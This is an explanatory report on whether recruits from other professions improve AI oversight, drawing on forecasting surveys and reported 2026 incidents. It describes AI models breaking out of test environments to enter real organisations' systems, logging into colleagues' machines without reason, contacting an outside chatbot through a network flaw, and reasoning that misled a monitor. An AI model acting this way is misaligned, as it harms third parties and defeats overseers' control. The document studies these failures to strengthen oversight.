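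The theorem also does not apply to a decision between release and refusal. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the theorem's assumptions contradict each other when there are only two options. The theorem assumes that no problem-solver always finds the right answer, which with two options means that each of them stays with the wrong one if they start there. But it also assumes that at least one of them would switch.

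The simulation also differs from most oversight work because every program in it receives the value of each point it tries, so all the programs rank answers the same way. Overseers judging whether a model is safe have no such measure, and they may reject a colleague's correct answer. The simulation is more like searching for ways to make a model misbehave, where testers try one approach after another and can often easily tell when one succeeds. A fraud investigator and a chemist might well find attacks that a room of engineers would miss. But someone on the team must still be able to tell whether a finding is real, as with the anthrax recipe that AISI's testers extracted.

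## Do experts from different fields judge AI differently, and do they make different mistakes?

The calculations for a mixed panel depend on how strongly errors correlate between professions, and so far that correlation has been an assumption. The closest thing to a measurement comes from surveys in which researchers ask people from several fields to forecast the same events in AI. It is easy to confuse whether the fields expect different things with whether they make different mistakes, which can be judged only once the outcome is known.

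Groups that disagree can still overestimate or underestimate together. If virologists expect 40 per cent of novices to complete a set of laboratory tasks, generalist forecasters expect 16 per cent, and the true figure is 5 per cent, both groups are too high, and a simple average of their estimates, 28 per cent, is still far too high.

### Forecasts by profession

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, with answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The institute put the same questions to 60 *superforecasters* (generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. Each question had a date and precise rules for settling it. Panellists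 forecast, for example, what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030.

Murphy and colleagues compared all six pairs of four professions on 68 forecasts that pointed clearly to faster or slower AI progress. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8 per cent. If the professions did not differ, a test at the 5 per cent level would still flag about 20. The roughly 12 extra differences are hard to interpret because someone who expects fast progress by 2027 usually expects it by 2030 too, so the comparisons are far from independent.

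The groups were also small, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. With 70 people in each, a standard test detects a gap of half a standard deviation about four times in five and often misses smaller ones. Even a gap of half a standard deviation would be small compared with the disagreement within each profession, because knowing which group a person belongs to would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation between individuals.

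Individuals disagreed a great deal. A quarter of the experts thought AI would assist with 9 per cent of work hours or less in 2030, and another quarter thought 30 per cent or more. The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. The four professions, the superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar median odds, but a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 per cent and a quarter put it above 81 per cent.

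Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' forecasts on each question into one distribution and split its variance into the average of each expert's own uncertainty and the spread of the experts' central forecasts. Across all the questions where experts gave a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the variance and their own uncertainty for 49 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that profession explained the disagreement.

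That weakens the case for hiring from other fields, because the expected gain from a mixed panel depends on errors correlating less across fields than within them. If every profession has the same average forecast on every question, two economists' errors are on average no more correlated than those of an economist and a computer scientist. An oversight body would then gain as much from another machine-learning researcher, chosen for unusual views, as from an economist.

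The survey's design probably makes the professions look more alike than they are. The institute sorted people by their current employer rather than their training, so a computer scientist who had moved to an AI company counted as industry. Everyone also saw the same background material, and Broomell and Budescu's model predicts that people who work from the same cues tend to agree. On work hours, every panellist saw a starting figure of 2 per cent for current AI assistance, so any error it caused would have affected all four professions. The figure came from an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4 per cent.

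Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI safety community has roots in effective altruism, among other movements. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28 per cent of the respondents, compared with 14 per cent of the people invited, under a deliberately broad definition that included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight, the overall results barely changed. This is mild evidence that one community's outlook does not drive expert forecasts of AI, at least on questions like these.

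### What changed in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of its 2026 rounds compare experts as a whole with superforecasters and the public, so they cannot show whether the professions have since moved apart. They do show experts and superforecasters moving closer together. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round, which repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact on society by 2040. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 10 a technology of the epoch, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

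On some questions, superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did. Their median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. In the next round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent from experts and 35 per cent from the public. A month later, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, superforecasters and experts both estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month.

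This convergence is weaker evidence of independent judgement than the agreement of 2025 was, because the institute reports results back to the panel and members can compare their forecasts with everyone else's before the next round. For some questions, members forecast their colleagues' opinions, which may differ from their own. In the first round, they forecast what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the experts' average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording in its report and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

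### Economists and AI staff on a rapid future

Experts from different professions may agree about the future they expect but disagree about the one an oversight body worries about. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast growth, employment and inequality, first as they expected things to go and then under three scenarios for AI. In the "rapid" scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

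The groups barely differed in what they actually expected to happen. Every group's median forecast for American economic growth up to 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5 per cent a year. Their forecasts under the rapid scenario differed more, and the gap grew with time. For the late 2040s, the economists' median was 3.5 per cent a year, the superforecasters' was 4.0 and the AI staff's was 5.3. An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5 per cent growth and in a little over 13 at 5.3 per cent. The AI staff also expected 8 per cent unemployment under that scenario, while the economists expected 6.

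Karger and colleagues still conclude that differences between groups were small relative to differences within them. The typical economist's own range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent, which easily includes the AI staff's higher median.

Karger and colleagues also split the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16.1 per cent, while disagreement about which level of AI would arrive, which the survey also asked about, accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Almost all the rest was individual uncertainty. This suggests that adding several economists to a panel would give it a wider range of views about AI's effects than about its progress. However, two economists who chose the same scenario may have pictured somewhat different AI systems.

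The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121, about 2.5 per cent, ended up in the final sample. They also suspect that some forecasters stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. Everyone saw the same charts, so this may also have made the groups' forecasts more similar.

### Four months of argument about extinction

An earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found a much wider split. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They estimated the chances of human extinction and of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes by 2100. Specialists put catastrophe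 at 20 per cent and extinction at 6 per cent, while superforecasters put them at 9 and 1 per cent. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12 per cent for specialists and about 2 per cent for superforecasters.

The participants then spent four months discussing their reasons, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if people weigh evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when they don't expect to be embarrassingly proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

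The tournament is weaker evidence of disagreement between professions than it first appears. Superforecasters are identified by their record of accuracy and come from many professions. The specialists had chosen to work on threats to humanity, and people who think a threat is serious are more likely to make it their career.

The type of question probably matters more. The 2025 panel mostly forecast things that will be measured, such as electricity use or test scores, and the groups nearly agreed on those. Nobody has data on human extinction, so a forecaster has to rely on general beliefs about technology and society. An overseer who must judge whether a future model could escape human control is in much the same position. Recruits from other fields may well disagree with insiders on that question, and the tournament gives little reason to think that discussion would resolve the disagreement.

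The institute later found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views about long-run risk, so a chair could not have used those track records to decide which side to trust on extinction either.

### Who was right about AI progress?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for four measures of AI progress. Three were standard language-model tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

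| Measure | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on every row of the table, but even they gave the actual outcomes only about a 25 per cent chance on average, 15 percentage points more than the generalists did. A panel that weighted the two groups equally would have given the outcomes about 17 per cent, so adding generalists to the AI specialists would have made the panel's forecasts of AI progress worse.

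The ranking reversed on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

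In each case the specialists expected more from the technology in their own field than the generalists did. Similarly, when superforecasters and AI experts on the 2025 panel disagreed, the superforecasters predicted less progress 86 per cent of the time. The median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8 per cent. A recruit who discounted the specialists' enthusiasm would have improved a panel's forecasts of hydrogen prices but worsened its forecasts of AI test scores. Nobody could have known in 2022 whether AI oversight would turn out to resemble the hydrogen case or the test-score case.

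Across all 38 questions, specialists forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so individual errors partly cancelled. But the median did not beat simply extending the existing trend, and on the AI questions specialists and superforecasters erred in the same direction.

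Later rounds of the expert panel contain more underestimates. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 per cent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

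Forecasters guess too low on some AI tests and about right on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were about right on tests of AI research engineering and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two others. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some respondents had assumed that Cybench would stay hard and had not extended the existing trend.

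### A trial with 153 novices

All the groups have also made the opposite mistake of expecting too much of AI. The clearest case is a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus by inserting DNA into human cells. Participants had all the materials but minimal instructions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

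Of the participants with only the internet, 6.6 per cent completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who also had language models. That is about five people against four, so the difference is not statistically significant. The trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from the models, but it found no sign of the large one that many people feared.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the outcome. The last column below shows the gap between each row's two figures, in percentage points.

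| | Internet only | With language models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | +10 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the largest errors. People who have handled cell cultures for years may forget how many ways a beginner can ruin them, but this explanation is a guess.

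All three groups' median forecasts for novices with language models were too high, though by very different amounts. No weighted average of the three medians could have been below 16 per cent, three times the true figure. These were real forecasts, and they shared a bias even though the groups had quite different training. Adding virologists to a panel of superforecasters would have made it less accurate. A panel of virologists would have improved a good deal with superforecasters on it, but it would still have been wrong about the main point.

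The virologists expected far more novices to succeed than the superforecasters did, with or without AI. But the gap between their medians for the two conditions, shown in the last column of the table, was 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8. This gap is only a rough guide to how much help the typical member of a group expected, but it suggests that the two groups had similar expectations of what a language model would add and disagreed mainly about how hard the laboratory work is. The virologists' training did not give them a very distinct view of AI, but it did give them a distinct view of virology, which turned out to be mistaken.

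The comparison between groups is noisy because it included only 17 virologists. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested reached statistical significance, although the virologists' high forecast for the language-model group came close. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the order of the three groups stayed the same more than 75 per cent of the time. Of the 15 most accurate individuals on 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

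Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their original median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent. This time, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The range of their forecasts also narrowed notably. In the 2022 tournament, four months of argument had moved neither side, but these forecasters had a measurement to react to. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may be conformity.

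### A threshold that models had already passed

In an earlier survey by the same institute, biologists and generalists underestimated how soon a language model would match expert virologists on a test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. They predicted when a model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after they answered.

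The mistake affected the experts' own estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, and said it would rise to 1.5 per cent if a model matched the virologists. The superforecasters answered similarly. Both groups thought this event was distant when it was only months away, although by their own estimates it would multiply the risk by five. If an oversight body had used these forecasts to schedule its preparations, consulting both groups instead of one would have given it almost no extra warning.

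Together with the trial, this survey shows why shared errors are hard to correct through hiring. Biologists and generalists both tended to underestimate how soon a model would pass a written virology test, and to overestimate how much models would help a beginner at the bench. A body that noticed the first error and recruited people with more faith in AI would have made the second error worse. In both cases, a test revealed the error and corrected every group at once. On this evidence, a recruit who can run a new test is more useful to a panel than one who brings another opinion about existing tests.

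### How far these forecasts carry over to oversight

Almost all the experts in these surveys already worked on AI or on the dangers it might worsen. Murphy and colleagues looked for economists who publish on AI or attend conferences about it, as well as leading economists from other fields, and most of their policy staff came from organisations that work on AI. The biorisk survey recruited partly through workshops on AI and biosecurity. An economist who has spent years reading about AI has probably absorbed many of the same papers and arguments as computer scientists. These surveys therefore mostly compare professions within the debate about AI.

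None of these studies sampled aviation or nuclear safety staff. The 2022 tournament asked about nuclear war, but that is a different subject from reactor safety. An air accident investigator who had never followed AI might be more independent of the machine-learning specialists than anyone on these panels, but might also be less accurate. There is slight evidence for this concern from the general public, who have the least contact with AI. The educated members of the public in the 2022 tournament were far less accurate than either the specialists or the superforecasters, though most of them lacked an accident investigator's professional training in risk.

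Forecasting is also a narrower task than oversight. A forecaster answers a fixed question with a number, while an overseer must decide whether the evidence about a model is good enough and what else to ask for. If outside recruits help mainly by asking questions that no insider had thought of, a survey with a fixed list of questions cannot detect that benefit. A forecaster also bears no responsibility for a release. Two people who both put the chance of serious misuse at 1 per cent may disagree about whether to hold the model back, because one comes from an industry that stops work for far smaller risks.

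The surveys probably capture people's own judgements better than a review meeting would, because panellists answer alone, without a senior engineer at the table, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy. If professions look this similar when people answer privately, deference is unlikely to be the main reason, and protecting recruits from it may reveal less disagreement than an oversight body hopes for.

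Oversight bodies most need a question-by-question comparison of individual errors among people from the same profession and among people from different ones, which the expert panel can eventually supply. The institute plans to run the survey for at least three years, and Murphy and colleagues intend to compare the accuracy of the four professions as the outcomes they forecast become known. The same records could show whether two economists are wrong on the same questions more often than an economist and a computer scientist are, at least among people who already follow AI.

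## What does each field bring to the review of an AI system?

Professions that forecast AI similarly may still check it differently. Most testing of AI models relies on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Benchmarks are easy to run and compare, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that they are often poor proxies for a system's effects in the world. They cite a study which found that many benchmarks of harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability. A recruit who knows another way to look for problems can give a panel evidence that the scores leave out.

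### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which versions of its model Claude entered the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

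In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth case that the first search had missed. In July the company had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also explained away strong evidence that their targets were real, or pursued their tasks recklessly, and that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

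These cases are convenient for comparing the six fields. No published investigation has divided the work by profession, so this report's account of what each specialist would examine first is illustrative.

### Aviation

After a crash, investigators reconstruct events from flight recorders, maintenance records and interviews. They look for every condition that made the accident possible, including some that had existed for years without doing harm. In many countries the investigating body has no power to punish anyone, so crews have less reason to hide mistakes. Airlines and regulators also collect reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes and often begin the same way.

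A reviewer trained in this work asks whether a smaller version of the failure has already happened, and what stopped it from getting worse. Benchmarks are little help here because someone has to imagine a failure before writing a test for it.

AI developers have started to study their near misses. In July 2026 OpenAI described testing new safeguards by replaying episodes from staff use in which a model had taken actions it should not have. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of those, the model found that a resource was missing, logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to log in to colleagues' machines, without a good reason. An aviation recruit would want such cases collected and sorted by what went wrong, long before one caused damage.

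Aviation also developed much of *human factors*, the study of how people notice, decide and err when they work with machines. A case at OpenAI in September 2026 shows where it could help. A model in training had used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

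The alarm worked, so a human factors specialist would study the delay. Perhaps the person on duty did not understand the alert, or had no authority to halt an expensive training run. OpenAI now has a control system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that does not include the time taken to decide, which may have been the slow part in September.

An air accident investigator reviewing Anthropic's incidents would probably start with the handover between the company and its partner, asking who was supposed to confirm that the machines were offline and what led each side to think they were. Anthropic has already adopted some of aviation's attitude, and describes its own review as a "blameless postmortem".

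The method fits AI badly for two reasons. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects thousands of later flights, but developers replace an AI model within months. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, and the company could not find a single root cause in their training. Investigators also lack a reliable equivalent of the flight recorder. The closest is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on this text in July to infer what the models believed.

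### Nuclear safety

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The operator states an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and explains why the evidence supports each one. The explanation matters as much as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A nuclear reviewer would ask why a model's failure at a set of known hacking tasks shows that it cannot attack in a new way.

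Nuclear engineers also draw *fault trees*. They put the event they want to prevent at the top and work down through the failures that could cause it, either alone or in combination. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, they give each failure a probability and calculate how likely the top event is. Here is a small tree, with invented numbers, for the event "a model under test attacks an outside system and nobody stops it".

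| Failure, per test exercise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone leaves an internet connection open by mistake | 2% |
| The model breaks through a working barrier | 0.5% |
| With a connection, the model attacks a real system | 10% |
| Monitoring fails to stop the attack | 20% |

Either of the first two failures gives the model a connection. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.98 × 0.995) = 0.0249

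The attack and the monitoring failure must then both happen as well, so the probability of the top event is

0.0249 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. The tree also shows where effort would pay. Halving the number of connections left open by mistake would lower the risk by 40 per cent, while halving the number of break-outs would lower it by only 10 per cent.

The multiplication assumes that monitoring is just as likely to work when a model attacks as at any other time. Anthropic's findings cast doubt on that. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. The faulty reasoning that accompanied the attack would also have disabled the alarm. If monitoring misses 90 per cent of attacks instead of 20 per cent, the risk rises to

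0.0249 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0022

or about 1 in 450. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and it does to safety barriers what correlated errors do to a panel of judges. A nuclear specialist looking into Anthropic's incidents would first list the safeguards and find out how many depended on the same belief that the machines were offline.

The probabilities are the weak point of this method. Engineers can estimate how often a standard pump will fail from the records of thousands of similar pumps. No such record exists for a new model's chance of breaking through a barrier, and that chance will probably grow as models improve. If it rose from 0.5 to 5 per cent, the risk in the first calculation would almost triple. A fault tree also contains only the failures that somebody thought of. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with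 signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits.

### Biosecurity

A biosecurity threat assessment starts with a person who wants to do harm. The assessor asks what skills and money this person has, what steps an attack would take, and at which step most people fail. The AI Security Institute lists this kind of work among the tasks of its chemical and biological team, which studies "realistic pathways to harm".

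In another invented example, an attacker must complete four steps: planning (80 per cent chance of success), obtaining materials (50 per cent), laboratory work (10 per cent) and production (50 per cent). The chance of completing all four is 2 per cent. A model that makes planning certain to succeed raises that only to 2.5 per cent, while one that doubles the chance of success in the laboratory raises it to 4 per cent. Written tests of biological knowledge mostly measure help with steps like planning, which were never the main obstacle. A biosecurity reviewer would therefore ask how much a high-scoring model would help someone who cannot yet keep cells alive.

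Hands-on skill matters because much laboratory technique is hard to put into words. A person who has done the work can often see where written instructions leave something out. This experience helps reviewers decide what to ask, but it is less reliable for answering those questions, as virologists showed when they overestimated novices in the 2026 laboratory trial.

Biosecurity specialists also look for barriers outside the model. In 2026 the California legislature passed a bill requiring makers of custom DNA to follow federal screening standards. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced OpenAI's support for the bill. A panel of machine-learning specialists might spend months getting a model to refuse dangerous requests without asking how easily the person sending them could buy the DNA.

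Biology laboratories decide how strictly to contain an organism before they work with it, and they are particularly cautious with unknown organisms. This habit is relevant to Anthropic's incidents, although they had nothing to do with biology. A biosecurity recruit would first ask who chose the level of containment for the tests involved, and what they assumed about the models. Anthropic has since drawn a similar lesson, that a test environment needs the same security as any other system its models run in, because testing is meant to find out what a new model can do.

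Threat assessment is less useful when the model itself is the source of the danger. An assessor can study the motives and resources of terrorist groups, though there are few past cases to learn from. There is no comparable history of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes, and a model may be able to complete steps at which people fail.

### Cybersecurity

Security specialists assume that someone is trying to make the system fail. This changes what counts as a good score. A safeguard that refuses 99.9 per cent of harmful requests looks strong, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

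1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

A security reviewer wants to know the worst result a determined person could get from an AI system, and how much time and money it would take, whereas a benchmark gives the average result over a fixed list of requests. Attackers also make a fault tree's calculations unreliable, because they look for the one combination of failures that defeats every barrier at once. Partly for such reasons, engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, and Feakins and colleagues think safety engineers would be surprised by recent proposals for a "national security safety case".

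The field's other useful habit is *vulnerability disclosure*, in which a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The practice took years of quarrels to establish, and AI developers now need something like it for the harm their own models do to others. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, although it could reach only two of them at first, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Lehane calls for a law requiring developers to give prompt written notice in such cases.

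Professional security testers agree in writing on which systems they may attack before they start. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and a security specialist would probably notice that omission first. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet.

But security experts were already involved, since the partner that built the exercises specialised in hacking tests. The earliest incident dated from January, yet neither the partner nor Anthropic noticed the open connection until July. Hiring people from the right field does little good if nobody asks them to check the part that fails. The partner's job was to test the model, and a specialist with the same training might have found the fault if asked to attack the test itself.

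Disclosure works less well for models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and repair them, but a model's tendency to misbehave is spread across billions of numbers, called weights. Training the model to refuse one request may not stop it from complying with many similar ones. Once a developer publishes the weights, the developer cannot repair the copies that other people hold.

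### Economics

An economist reviewing a safety test would want to know who paid for it and what they were paying for. A developer that hires an evaluator may hire it again next year, and gains nothing commercially from a result that delays a release. Even an honest evaluator may therefore put more effort into the kinds of test that clients value. Casper and colleagues make a related complaint about policy research. They found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had ties to for-profit companies that the original article did not disclose.

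An economist reviewing Anthropic's incidents would start with the contract. If it rewarded realistic, difficult exercises delivered quickly, the partner would have had little reason to spend time checking the network. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in the arrangement but bore some of the harm. Economists call this an *externality*, and the usual remedies are liability for the damage or a rule requiring the parties to take more care.

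Economists are also trained in *causal inference*, the methods for working out what caused a result when many things changed together. These methods compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions about poisons adds little danger if a search engine would have answered the same ones, and a benchmark score does not include a comparison with the search engine.

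Anthropic's investigators used this kind of reasoning. They restarted a model from a chosen point in the record of an incident, changed the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. Stronger hints that the setting was real made the model in the most serious case more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model became much less likely to proceed when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Economists can rarely rerun history with one fact changed, so an economist who joined an AI oversight body would find these experiments unusually good.

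The same training would make the economist wary of another of Anthropic's comparisons. In a simulation of the incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in how it trains its models explain the improvement, and a separate experiment, in which more safety-related training reduced biased reasoning, provides some support for this. But successive models differ in many ways, so the improvement alone cannot show which change caused it.

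Incentive analysis suits companies better than models because it assumes someone with fairly stable aims who responds to rewards, and a model's behaviour can change with the wording of an instruction. The experiments also have limits. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so they could behave differently on a real network.

### Social science

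Most safeguards for AI depend on a person at some point, whether to read an alert, approve an action or sign a report. Psychologists can test whether people do these jobs as well as the safeguards require. In Anthropic's investigation, a model's reasoning misled an automated monitor, and it might mislead a human reviewer just as easily. A benchmark of the model wouldn't show this, because it doesn't test reviewers. To find out, a psychologist could randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give both the same records of model behaviour, but remove the written reasoning from one group's copies. If the group that saw the reasoning caught fewer attacks, the body would know to have some reviewers judge the actions without it.

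Such experiments need more people than an oversight body may have. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of attacks without the reasoning and 60 per cent with it. If each reviewer makes one judgement, a standard test needs about 80 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Students or members of the public would be easier to recruit, but they may be more or less easily fooled than professionals. Developers may also have replaced the model by the time the results are ready.

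Sociologists study how organisations come to accept danger. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers and managers gradually came to treat signs of damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it. She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

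Someone with this training would begin an inquiry at Anthropic by finding out whose job it was to read the test records. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and staff may have grown used to reading only the score. The researcher would interview people at several levels and compare what they did with the written procedure. This work is slow and requires access that companies seldom give to outsiders. It also tends to produce a persuasive account of one organisation, with no easy way to tell how common the problem is elsewhere.

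### Attempts to apply these methods to AI

Researchers have been trying to bring these methods into AI for several years. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, drew seven lessons from the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Dobbe argued that technical choices alone can never make a model safe, because the danger also depends on who uses it, where, and under what rules. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people working in the AI industry about two established methods. In one, engineers list the ways each component can fail and what would follow. In the other, which Leveson developed, they look for unsafe instructions and missing feedback anywhere in a system, including among its managers. The interviewees thought that both could usefully structure their work,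 but the industry's fast pace would make them hard to adopt.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, also 2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries and suggested how AI developers could use each one. Neither this paper nor the study by Rismani and colleagues, which collected first reactions, tested whether the methods made any AI system safer.

Of the tools these fields bring to AI review, safety cases are the most developed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four types. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that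 developers use such arguments to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed other tools from nuclear safety and biosafety, including planned inspections, safety buffers and backup defences.

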